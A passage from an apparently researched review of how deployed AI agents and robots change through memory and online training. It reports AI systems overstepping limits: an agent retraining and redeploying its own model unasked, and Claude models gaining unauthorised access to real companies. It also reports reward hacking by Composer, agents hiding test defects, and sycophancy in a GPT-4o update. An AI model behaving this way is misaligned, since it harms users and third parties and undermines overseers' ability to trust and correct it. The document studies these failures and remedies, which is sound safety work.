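In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues' coding agent collected strategies from real programming problems, but the researchers wrote the memories and feedback for their 40 service and medical cases themselves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues scripted the user's side of the conversation and let each agent write its own notes. Their experiments are better evidence that harmless requests are enough to cause trouble, because the agents' histories contain no reward for a bad shortcut. *Your Agent May Misevolve* covers more kinds of change and follows some of them over time. *The Memory Trap* follows change over time only for the test repairs, and those results depend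 on six sequences of notes per model. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of defects after ten sessions but 18% after fifteen, and with so few sequences, the difference may be due more to particular notes than to the number of sessions.

Both studies simulated the stakes, and no real money moved. A model that suspected this might have behaved more recklessly than it would in a real company, although that wouldn't explain why the same model was careful without its notes. The use of model judges is a smaller problem than it might seem, because some of the results didn't depend on them alone. Liang and colleagues detected hidden defects by running the altered test against the broken program, and counted unsafe actions from what the agent did. Sonnet 4.6 scored most of the feedback on users' work, including feedback it had given itself. Shao and colleagues had both a model and a person judge the 40 cases, but only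 a model judged the reuse of tools.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers chose test tasks on which the memory could only mislead. A deployed agent also meets many tasks where its notes are right, so these percentages don't measure how often it would do harm. There is also some evidence that agents can modify themselves without becoming less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, found misevolution through memory and tools in most of the models it covers. But it found no decline in safety when agents modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

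### Remedies

The simplest remedy Shao and colleagues tried was to remind the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering about 28% of the earlier drop. In the 40 cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A similar reminder in the AFlow workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. They also gave a self-trained model a short round of safety training afterwards, which raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also concludes that reminders offer only superficial protection.

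Changing the memory itself looks more promising. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with contaminated memories, reports that agents did much better when they could correct entries and look up outside knowledge than when they only received safety instructions. Zhao and colleagues had agents store their refusals of harmful tasks alongside their successes. This limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks, so copying past behaviour can make an agent too cautious as well as too eager.

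Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, checked an agent's memories when it wrote them and when it reused them. Their test is harsher than the others because an attacker supplies half of the tasks from which the agent learns. When the agent saves a procedure, one program marks the unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them, but cannot add anything. Later, the system ranks procedures by usefulness and risk, and retires those that have led to harm. In new sessions with harmless tasks, the rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the deletions also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A variant that first tried each repair on harmless tasks preserved more usefulness and still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

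*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's model frozen and updates two safety layers around it. One layer consists of written rules, memories, procedures and permissions, which the system revises after every task. The other is a guard, a small model that labels the agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The system periodically retrains the guard on its past decisions, using RL with a KL penalty and a reward that penalizes passing an unsafe action more than blocking a safe one. The researchers ran the system on 1,024 tasks in sequence, then froze the whole system and tested it on 300 other tasks.

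| System | Unsafe outcomes, sequence | Unsafe outcomes, new tasks | Success, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 74.7 | 74.7 | 18.7 |
| Fixed guard | 28.1 | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| SHE, an earlier adaptive layer | 24.1 | 29.2 | 54.4 |
| SafeCoEvo, guard not retrained | 18.0 | 7.7 | 80.0 |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.0 | 7.7 | 81.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the written rules. Retraining the guard on the first half of the sequence did not change the rate of unsafe outcomes on the new tasks, but retraining it on the whole sequence lowered the rate to 5.7%. The agent also completed far more tasks, so it had not become safer by refusing everything.

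These are the best results of any remedy here, but the experiment addressed a somewhat different question. Many of the tasks contained attacks, and the agent's own model never changed. More importantly, the benchmark reliably reported after every task whether the outcome was safe. A company whose only feedback is customer ratings lacks this information, and its safety layer could learn the same lesson as the refund agent. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its original scope and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They tested neither idea, but the second seems sensible even without an experiment, since it requires only one question and doesn't depend on the memory being well written.

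### When an agent retrains its own model

All of these remedies assume that developers know which parts of the agent can change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a case where that assumption failed. A coding agent maintained an application that ran on the same model as the agent. Users were getting wrong answers, and the agent was told to make the application handle their requests correctly. It retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, although nobody had told it to train or replace anything.

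Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole replacement than at proposing it. Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, both for every service that used the model and for the agent's own later sessions. Developers who give an agent access to its weights should therefore assume it may change them, even if its only official way of learning is a file of notes.

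## Trials with physical robots

A simulator can reset a fallen robot, but in the real world somebody has to pick it up, and it may be broken. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) thought that even three to five minutes of practice might be too much for a robot that doesn't yet know how to walk on rocks, so they did all the training in simulation. Later researchers have let robots learn from their real work, with people nearby to reset the scene and sometimes take over.

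### Adapting in half a second

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for conditions its designers can't predict. The simulator varies the friction, load, motor strength and sensor noise, and RL trains the policy to walk under all of them. But one way of walking has to suit both ice and concrete, so the policy tends to become overcautious.

Kumar and colleagues wanted their robot, a four-legged machine weighing 12 kg, to walk differently on different ground. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has three steps:

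1. Describe the simulated conditions by 17 numbers e, which cover the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(e).
2. Train a base policy that chooses joint movements from the robot's current state, its previous action and z. RL trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to contain whatever matters for walking.
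3. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the right answer. A real robot needs this module because it can't measure e directly.

The module can make this estimate because the same motor command moves the robot differently on ice or under a heavy load. The researchers trained the module while the simulated robot walked using the module's estimates, even early on when they were poor. Otherwise the training data would have included only smooth walking, and the module might have failed when the robot stumbled.

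In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training conditions, the method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for domain randomisation and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. With plastic wrapped round its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. The estimate of z changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the ground was slippery. The robot also carried up to 12 kg, although the training loads had only gone up to 6 kg. It was less reliable on the steps of a hiking trail, where it succeeded in 70% of trials. It had no camera, and sudden drops sometimes made it fall.

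The indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, and a method that failed drastically got only two, to spare the hardware.

This is in-context adaptation, as in meta-RL, so the robot can soon correct a wrong estimate. But it keeps no record older than half a second, so if it crossed the same waxed floor every morning, it would have to start slipping each time before it adjusted.

### Practising in a learned model

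Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, change the weights but do most of the training away from the robot. Their two-legged robot weighs about 19 kg and has pointed feet. They tested it with a 15 kg load and on oiled ground, both outside the range of its original training. The method works like this:

1. Train a policy in simulation, along with a dynamics model that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and actions.
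2. Collect about 30 minutes of real movement in the new condition, using 20 versions of the policy saved during training.
3. Adjust the dynamics model to fit the real data.
4. Train the policy further inside the adjusted model, without moving the robot.

The original policy failed all five real trials with the load and all five on oil. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the load and in all five on oil. In simulation, it did better than Rapid Motor Adaptation with the load (97% against 70%) and slightly better on slippery ground (99% against 95%). A policy trained by domain randomisation on loads of up to 20 kg made the robot walk on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure.

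The learned model can be badly wrong about movements it has little data on. In one test, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately in the simulator. Collecting the same amount of data from 320 policies instead of one raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90. The researchers also train several versions of the model's output layers and subtract their disagreement from the reward, which discourages the policy from relying on uncertain predictions. Each imagined run lasts two seconds. When the researchers extended the runs to 20 seconds, errors accumulated and success on slippery ground fell from 93.6% to 12.6%.

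This method reduces risky practice but can't eliminate it, because data about oil has to come from a robot walking on oil. Dai and colleagues used policies they considered controllable and left safer data collection to future work. They don't report how often the robot fell while collecting the data.

### Learning from good and bad attempts

For tasks such as folding laundry, many robots now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA usually learns by imitating people who operate the robot remotely. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence (2025) added RL on the robot's own attempts.

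A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second network learns to estimate the value V of a situation, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares the estimates before and after the next 50 steps, about one second:

A = −50 + V(after) − V(before)

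Suppose the network estimates that a robot folding a shirt has 400 steps left, and one second later that it has 320 left. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If it instead drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is −70.

The training program labels roughly the best 40% of actions "positive" and the rest "negative". Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to reproduce all the actions, with the label as an extra input. In deployment it always receives the positive label, so it can learn from failed attempts without repeating them.

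The group trained a separate version of the model for each task. For espresso, they collected 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. Learning from these attempts roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and varied laundry and more than doubled successes per hour. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

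Each round of training starts from the original pretrained network, because the group found that this helped avoid drift. Damage to the weights in one round therefore doesn't carry over to the next, but bad data can, since the group keeps the data from every round.

### Fleets that share a policy

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one VLA for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking shop shelves. The others, such as brewing tea and packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. The only reward was 1 for a successful attempt. People took over from the robots when they judged it necessary.

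The researchers first trained the model by imitation, then by RL on 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of which showed failures or deliberate exploration of mistakes. The fleet then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The average score rose from 0.76 after imitation to 0.88 after training on the recordings and 0.95 after the fleet's work. More of the improvement came from the recordings than from the fleet's new experience, although the two contributed about equally on the long tasks, where the score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and then to 0.91. Evaluators scored each step separately and gave half a point for a small flaw or a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded.

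The new policy reached the robots in a median of 38 seconds, and each robot loaded it before its next attempt. Wang and colleagues do not describe any test that a policy had to pass before the robots loaded it.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used as many as 96 robots and no human corrections after the initial training. Operators still labelled each attempt, reset the scene and watched for danger. The learning method takes about three seconds of recording from just before a failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments, and never trains it to imitate a failed attempt.

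The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. They tested every policy in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
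| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 |

Robots can also get worse by learning from their own successes. With eight robots, the policies for stool assembly and phone packaging ended up below their starting level. With 16 robots, packaging success rose to 86.7%, but without the search for similar moments it fell to 64.2%. Success also fell below the starting level, to 75.0%, when the robots received a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500. The researchers suggest that small fleets collect too few kinds of successful behaviour and that very frequent updates give robots too little experience with each version.

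During a run of almost eight hours with all 96 robots, some robot had a fault every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. The software restarted the affected robot's program while the others continued. It also discarded any movement it had computed before the crash, because the robot might no longer be in the position that movement was meant for. These safeguards contain crashes and lost connections, but they don't detect a policy that has learned something harmful.

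### Trying out an update before keeping it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, test each update during deployment and reject it if it performs badly. Their system, ROBO-COP, uses a language model called the orchestrator to write a program for each task. The program can call a vision-language-action model (VLA) or use scripted movements. After each attempt, the orchestrator records what worked.

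1. Two automated judges, one reading the program's records and one watching the video, split each attempt into skills such as "pick up the cup". The system keeps the successful ones as training data, even if the whole attempt failed.
2. A language model decides whether there is enough useful data to retrain the VLA, and names the skills that should improve.
3. The system trains a candidate and tries it for a limited number of attempts, ten in the real-world trials. The old policy remains available as a fallback.
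4. The system adopts the candidate only if a model reviewing its attempts confirms the intended skills, overall success has not dropped by more than a set margin, and neither have the skills added by earlier updates, where there is enough data to compare.
5. The orchestrator marks old advice against using the VLA as unverified. Otherwise a note such as "use scripted grasps because the VLA drops the block" could prevent it from using a skill the VLA has since learned.

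People still had to reset the scene, but they didn't label the training data. On each of three real tasks, the robot made 50 attempts while learning, followed by 20 tests. A comparison system had the same orchestrator and memory but never changed its VLA. These are the test success rates in per cent:

| Task | Update | VLA never changed | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Rejected | 40 | 40 |
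| Lidded pot | Adopted | 35 | 70 |
| Mustard and carrots | None attempted | 40 | 40 |
| Average | | 38.3 | 50.0 |

The average improved only because of one task, where ROBO-COP succeeded in 14 of 20 tests instead of 7. This is encouraging, but 20 tests are too few to establish the size of the effect. On the third task, success was only 20% when the researchers skipped the check and forced an update, which is some evidence that the system's caution is justified.

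A larger simulated experiment covered ten tasks with 50 tests each. ROBO-COP averaged 73.8%, compared with 64.8% when the VLA never changed and 65.8% when the system retrained it on a fixed schedule and adopted every version. The check rejected 5 of 12 candidate versions. But on the three tasks that the original VLA could already do alone, ROBO-COP scored 80.0%, lower than the 89.3% for the system with the unchanged VLA. So the check prevented some bad updates but did not guarantee that the system kept all its earlier performance.

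Ten attempts are also a small sample for such a decision. Suppose the current policy succeeds 40% of the time and a candidate only 20%. The candidate would still succeed in at least four of ten attempts about 12% of the time, and a check of overall success alone would then let it through. The separate checks on skills should catch some of these cases.

### Safety was rarely the outcome

The two walking studies measured falls, because a robot that falls has failed its task. Kumar and colleagues also measured how hard the robot's feet hit the ground in simulation. In the four studies of robot arms, the main results cover task success and sometimes speed, but not the number of collisions. Some accidents, such as spilling the coffee in the espresso task, count as failures, but a robot that bumps into a person and then completes its task could still receive a success label. Wang and colleagues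 acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety during operation.

The number of times a person has to take over from the robot would be a useful measure, and operators already have to record it. Amin et al. and Wang et al. used these takeovers as training data, but neither reports whether takeovers became rarer as the robots learned.

Evidence about lost skills is also limited. ROBO-COP adopted an update only if the policy retained skills from earlier updates. Wang and colleagues' shared policy scored higher than the imitation-trained policy on each of the eight tasks, but they didn't test tasks outside that set. Amin and colleagues specialised policies for one task and don't report whether those policies could still do the many other tasks they could do originally. Dai and colleagues don't report how the robot walks on a dry floor with the policy they adapted to oiled ground.

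Theories of safe exploration require some prior knowledge of what is dangerous. In these trials, that knowledge came mostly from human demonstrations and from people who could step in. The robots also explored little. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as mostly greedy, with new behaviour coming from randomness in the policy and from human corrections. Limited exploration makes accidents during learning less likely, but the results provide little evidence about how safely a robot would experiment without supervision.

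### How errors could spread through a fleet

Sharing experience helps most with rare problems. If a lift door jams once in 2,000 deliveries and each robot makes 100 deliveries a day, a single robot has the problem about every 20 days. A fleet of 96 robots has it almost five times a day, and every robot can use what one of them learned.

A mistake can spread in the same way. If one robot scans the tag but keeps the medicine and still gets a success label, training may teach the whole fleet to do the same. With in-context adaptation, one robot's wrong estimate of the floor affects only that robot.

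*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides some indirect evidence. Its tests on robots outside the training fleet show that both improvements and declines carry over to other machines, since the policies trained with eight robots did worse on these robots too. In an earlier stage that used human corrections, training on data from a single robot sometimes made the policy worse on other robots. The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

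None of these studies deliberately gave one robot a faulty camera or false success labels and measured the effect on the others. This test would be fairly easy to add to a fleet trial and would show how much bad data the shared policy can tolerate.

Until then, it seems sensible to try each update on a few robots before sending it to the rest. This would delay improvements, and a short trial would still miss rare faults. If an update causes a collision once in 1,000 attempts, ten trial attempts have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

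## Products in public use and reported failures

Even a fleet of 96 robots collects little experience compared with popular software. Tab, the completion model in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept or ignore its suggestions. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Other developers also train on what their users do, though usually more slowly. These companies' reports describe real users, whom most experiments leave out, but the companies decide what to measure and publish.

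### Learning when to stay silent

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing if the user will accept it at least 25% of the time. Cursor's simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

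0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size, among other things.

The RL algorithm needs suggestions from the current version of the model, because data from an older version come from a different policy. Cursor therefore has to release each version to collect the data for the next one. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

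The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. This is an improvement, but accepting a suggestion shows only that it looked right to the user at the time.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's agent model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live use:

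1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Calculate how to change the weights, and update them.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. Release it if the results are good, and start again.

A round takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the method improved Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and the model responded faster (−10.3% latency). Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether these are relative changes. If 20% of conversations contained a dissatisfied message before, a relative drop of 3.13% would bring that to 19.4%, while a drop of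 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 16.9%.

The tests in step 4 compare each version with the one before it, so they protect against a sudden decline better than a slow one. If they allowed each version to lose half a percentage point on some measure, ten releases could lose five points in about two days and still pass every test. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would detect the accumulated loss.

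A loop that can replace the model every five hours also makes Pacchiardi and colleagues' distinction between continual learning and new releases less clear.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two reward hacks during this training. The first was possible because Cursor's software discarded any example with an invalid tool call. By making an invalid call, Composer could avoid the negative reward it would usually earn for an honest attempt at a task it was likely to fail. It began to do this on hard tasks, and Cursor believes it did so deliberately. The company fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

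In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0 (invented figures). Asking a question then has the higher expected reward whenever a good edit is less than 50% likely, even if the user's request is clear. The Tab example has the same reward structure, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back suggestions that were likely to be bad. Without a change to the reward, Composer would have edited much less often. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

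This hack is awkward for safety because a careful agent should often ask before taking a risky action. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a reward that pushes the editing rate back up could also remove some useful questions. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether it did.

### Do users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. This is true by definition, but Composer's reward evidently did not fully capture what users wanted.

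In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get more reward. Live training can't reinforce a trick that works only in a simulator.

However, Cursor's own examples don't show that users find hacks sooner. Monitoring revealed the unnecessary questions, and the company doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls. Monitoring also worked in simulation, without any users. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later version had to rebuild features deleted from a program, and automated monitoring tools found that it once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

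Users are also poor detectors of hacks they enjoy. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to attract heart reactions, which users left on only about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. An A/B test compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

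| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Of the three versions, the one trained with the highest weight on hearts did best when judged by hearts alone, but it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. The researchers found this by examining the responses.

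The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the group relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained on heart reactions. Oxford AIGI described the same pressure to refuse less in a thought experiment about a coding assistant, and here it appears in data from a real product.

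Han and colleagues report their test much more fully than Cursor does. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for that increase and under 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

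Live tests can catch a reward hack that makes people use the product less. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced users' depth of engagement by 2.9%, even though a learned reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a figure above 65% or a large gap between the two figures as a warning.

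*OneRec-V2 Technical Report (2025)*, on a video recommender, likewise argues that direct user feedback leads to less reward hacking than a learned reward model. In its live test, watch time rose by 0.61% with user feedback and 0.54% with the reward model. But watch time doesn't measure whether people later regret watching. Version 12 failed on the measure Meta was tracking, but a chatbot that flatters its users may do well on all such measures.

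### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update like that in April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models by RL on a weighted combination of rewards, such as those for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

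Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on the ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. Adding the ratings at half weight leaves the honest answer ahead, 1.25 to 1.15. Reducing the main reward's weight to 0.6, without adding the ratings, also leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.60 to 0.42. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.87 to 0.85.

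Results from OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some had concerns about its tone. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

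OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

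The A/B test used real conversations and compared the old weights with the new ones, so unrepresentative test inputs were not to blame. The test came close to measuring the second bracket directly. But B, the rate of bad outputs, includes only what the evaluators have decided to call bad. The test recorded whether users liked the answers, and flattering answers scored well.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, decided to give testers' impressions more weight, and planned to have volunteers try some updates and give feedback before release. It also wanted to use feedback in a way that reflects long-term satisfaction. This would address the cause more directly than another test does, but long-term satisfaction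 takes longer to measure, so it is hard to use with frequent updates.

### How goblins spread

A reward for one kind of conversation can change a model's behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

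"Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same training problems that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

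OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had instructions to use the Nerdy personality. During training, though, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI later reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many of these mentions, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

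OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI gave Codex, its coding product, an instruction against them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues group this case with emergent misalignment because in both, training one disposition changed another. The goblins are good evidence that this happens in a leading developer's ordinary training, not only in experiments designed to produce it. They were unusually easy to trace because anyone can count how often a word appears. If the reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers instead, the same process could have spread overconfidence, which no simple search would have found.

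### Failures without further training

A system can also behave differently from how it did in tests even if nobody has updated it. In July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, described a fourth.

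All four failures happened during security exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the context kept growing, but the models' weights did not change. These failures therefore belong mainly in the first bracket. Anthropic's earlier tests had not included an exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits.

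In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

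The company then built a simulated version of the situation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real use because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

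The configuration error doesn't explain every reported incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

### What company accounts leave out

Companies can best explain these failures because they have the rewards, training data and records. No outsider could have worked out that Cursor's software was discarding broken tool calls, or which reward favoured goblins. One well-documented case is also enough to show that a failure can happen in a real product.

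Public reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other updates made a model more flattering or less careful without attracting attention. Users had noticed both the flattery and the goblins before OpenAI explained them, and companies can more easily keep problems secret when users don't notice them. Companies can also have commercial motives for disclosing failures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July report was a genuine warning or marketing.

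Anthropic came closest to counting incidents systematically. It first searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. A wider search of 481 million records from testing and training found the same four and nothing else of similar severity. These searches covered Anthropic's internal runs, so they don't give a failure rate for Claude in public use. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate with access to records and staff.

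It is hard to identify what caused a failure without a controlled comparison. OpenAI changed several things in the GPT-4o update and hasn't published tests of the model with each change removed in turn, so its explanation remains a plausible judgement. Anthropic cautioned that its July incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The A/B tests at Cursor and Meta had control groups, so they are the strongest evidence here on the effects of an update, but only for the outcomes they recorded. Meta's tests lasted a week, so they can't show how using a more engaging chatbot for a year affects people.

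Even a large test can miss an increase in a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 responses and an update doubles that rate. If the company tested a million responses from each version, it would expect about 10 cases from the old version and 20 from the new one. Chance alone quite often produces differences of five or six cases, so a gap of 10 would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. This calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every case, but the users who received the advice may have given it a thumbs-up.

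## How a system that keeps changing is tested and regulated

A company that updates a model can rerun its safety tests and compare the results. If the share of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the model may have become worse, or the difference may be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that telling these two rates apart reliably takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. One well-known test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions. Asking each one hundreds of times helps less than it seems, because answers to the same question are not independent.

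### Measuring the noise first

Kaplan's instrument compares two versions of a model on three sets of questions. Thirty questions test self-interest, for example whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty comes in six wordings. The third set is 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model classifies every answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers between the two versions.

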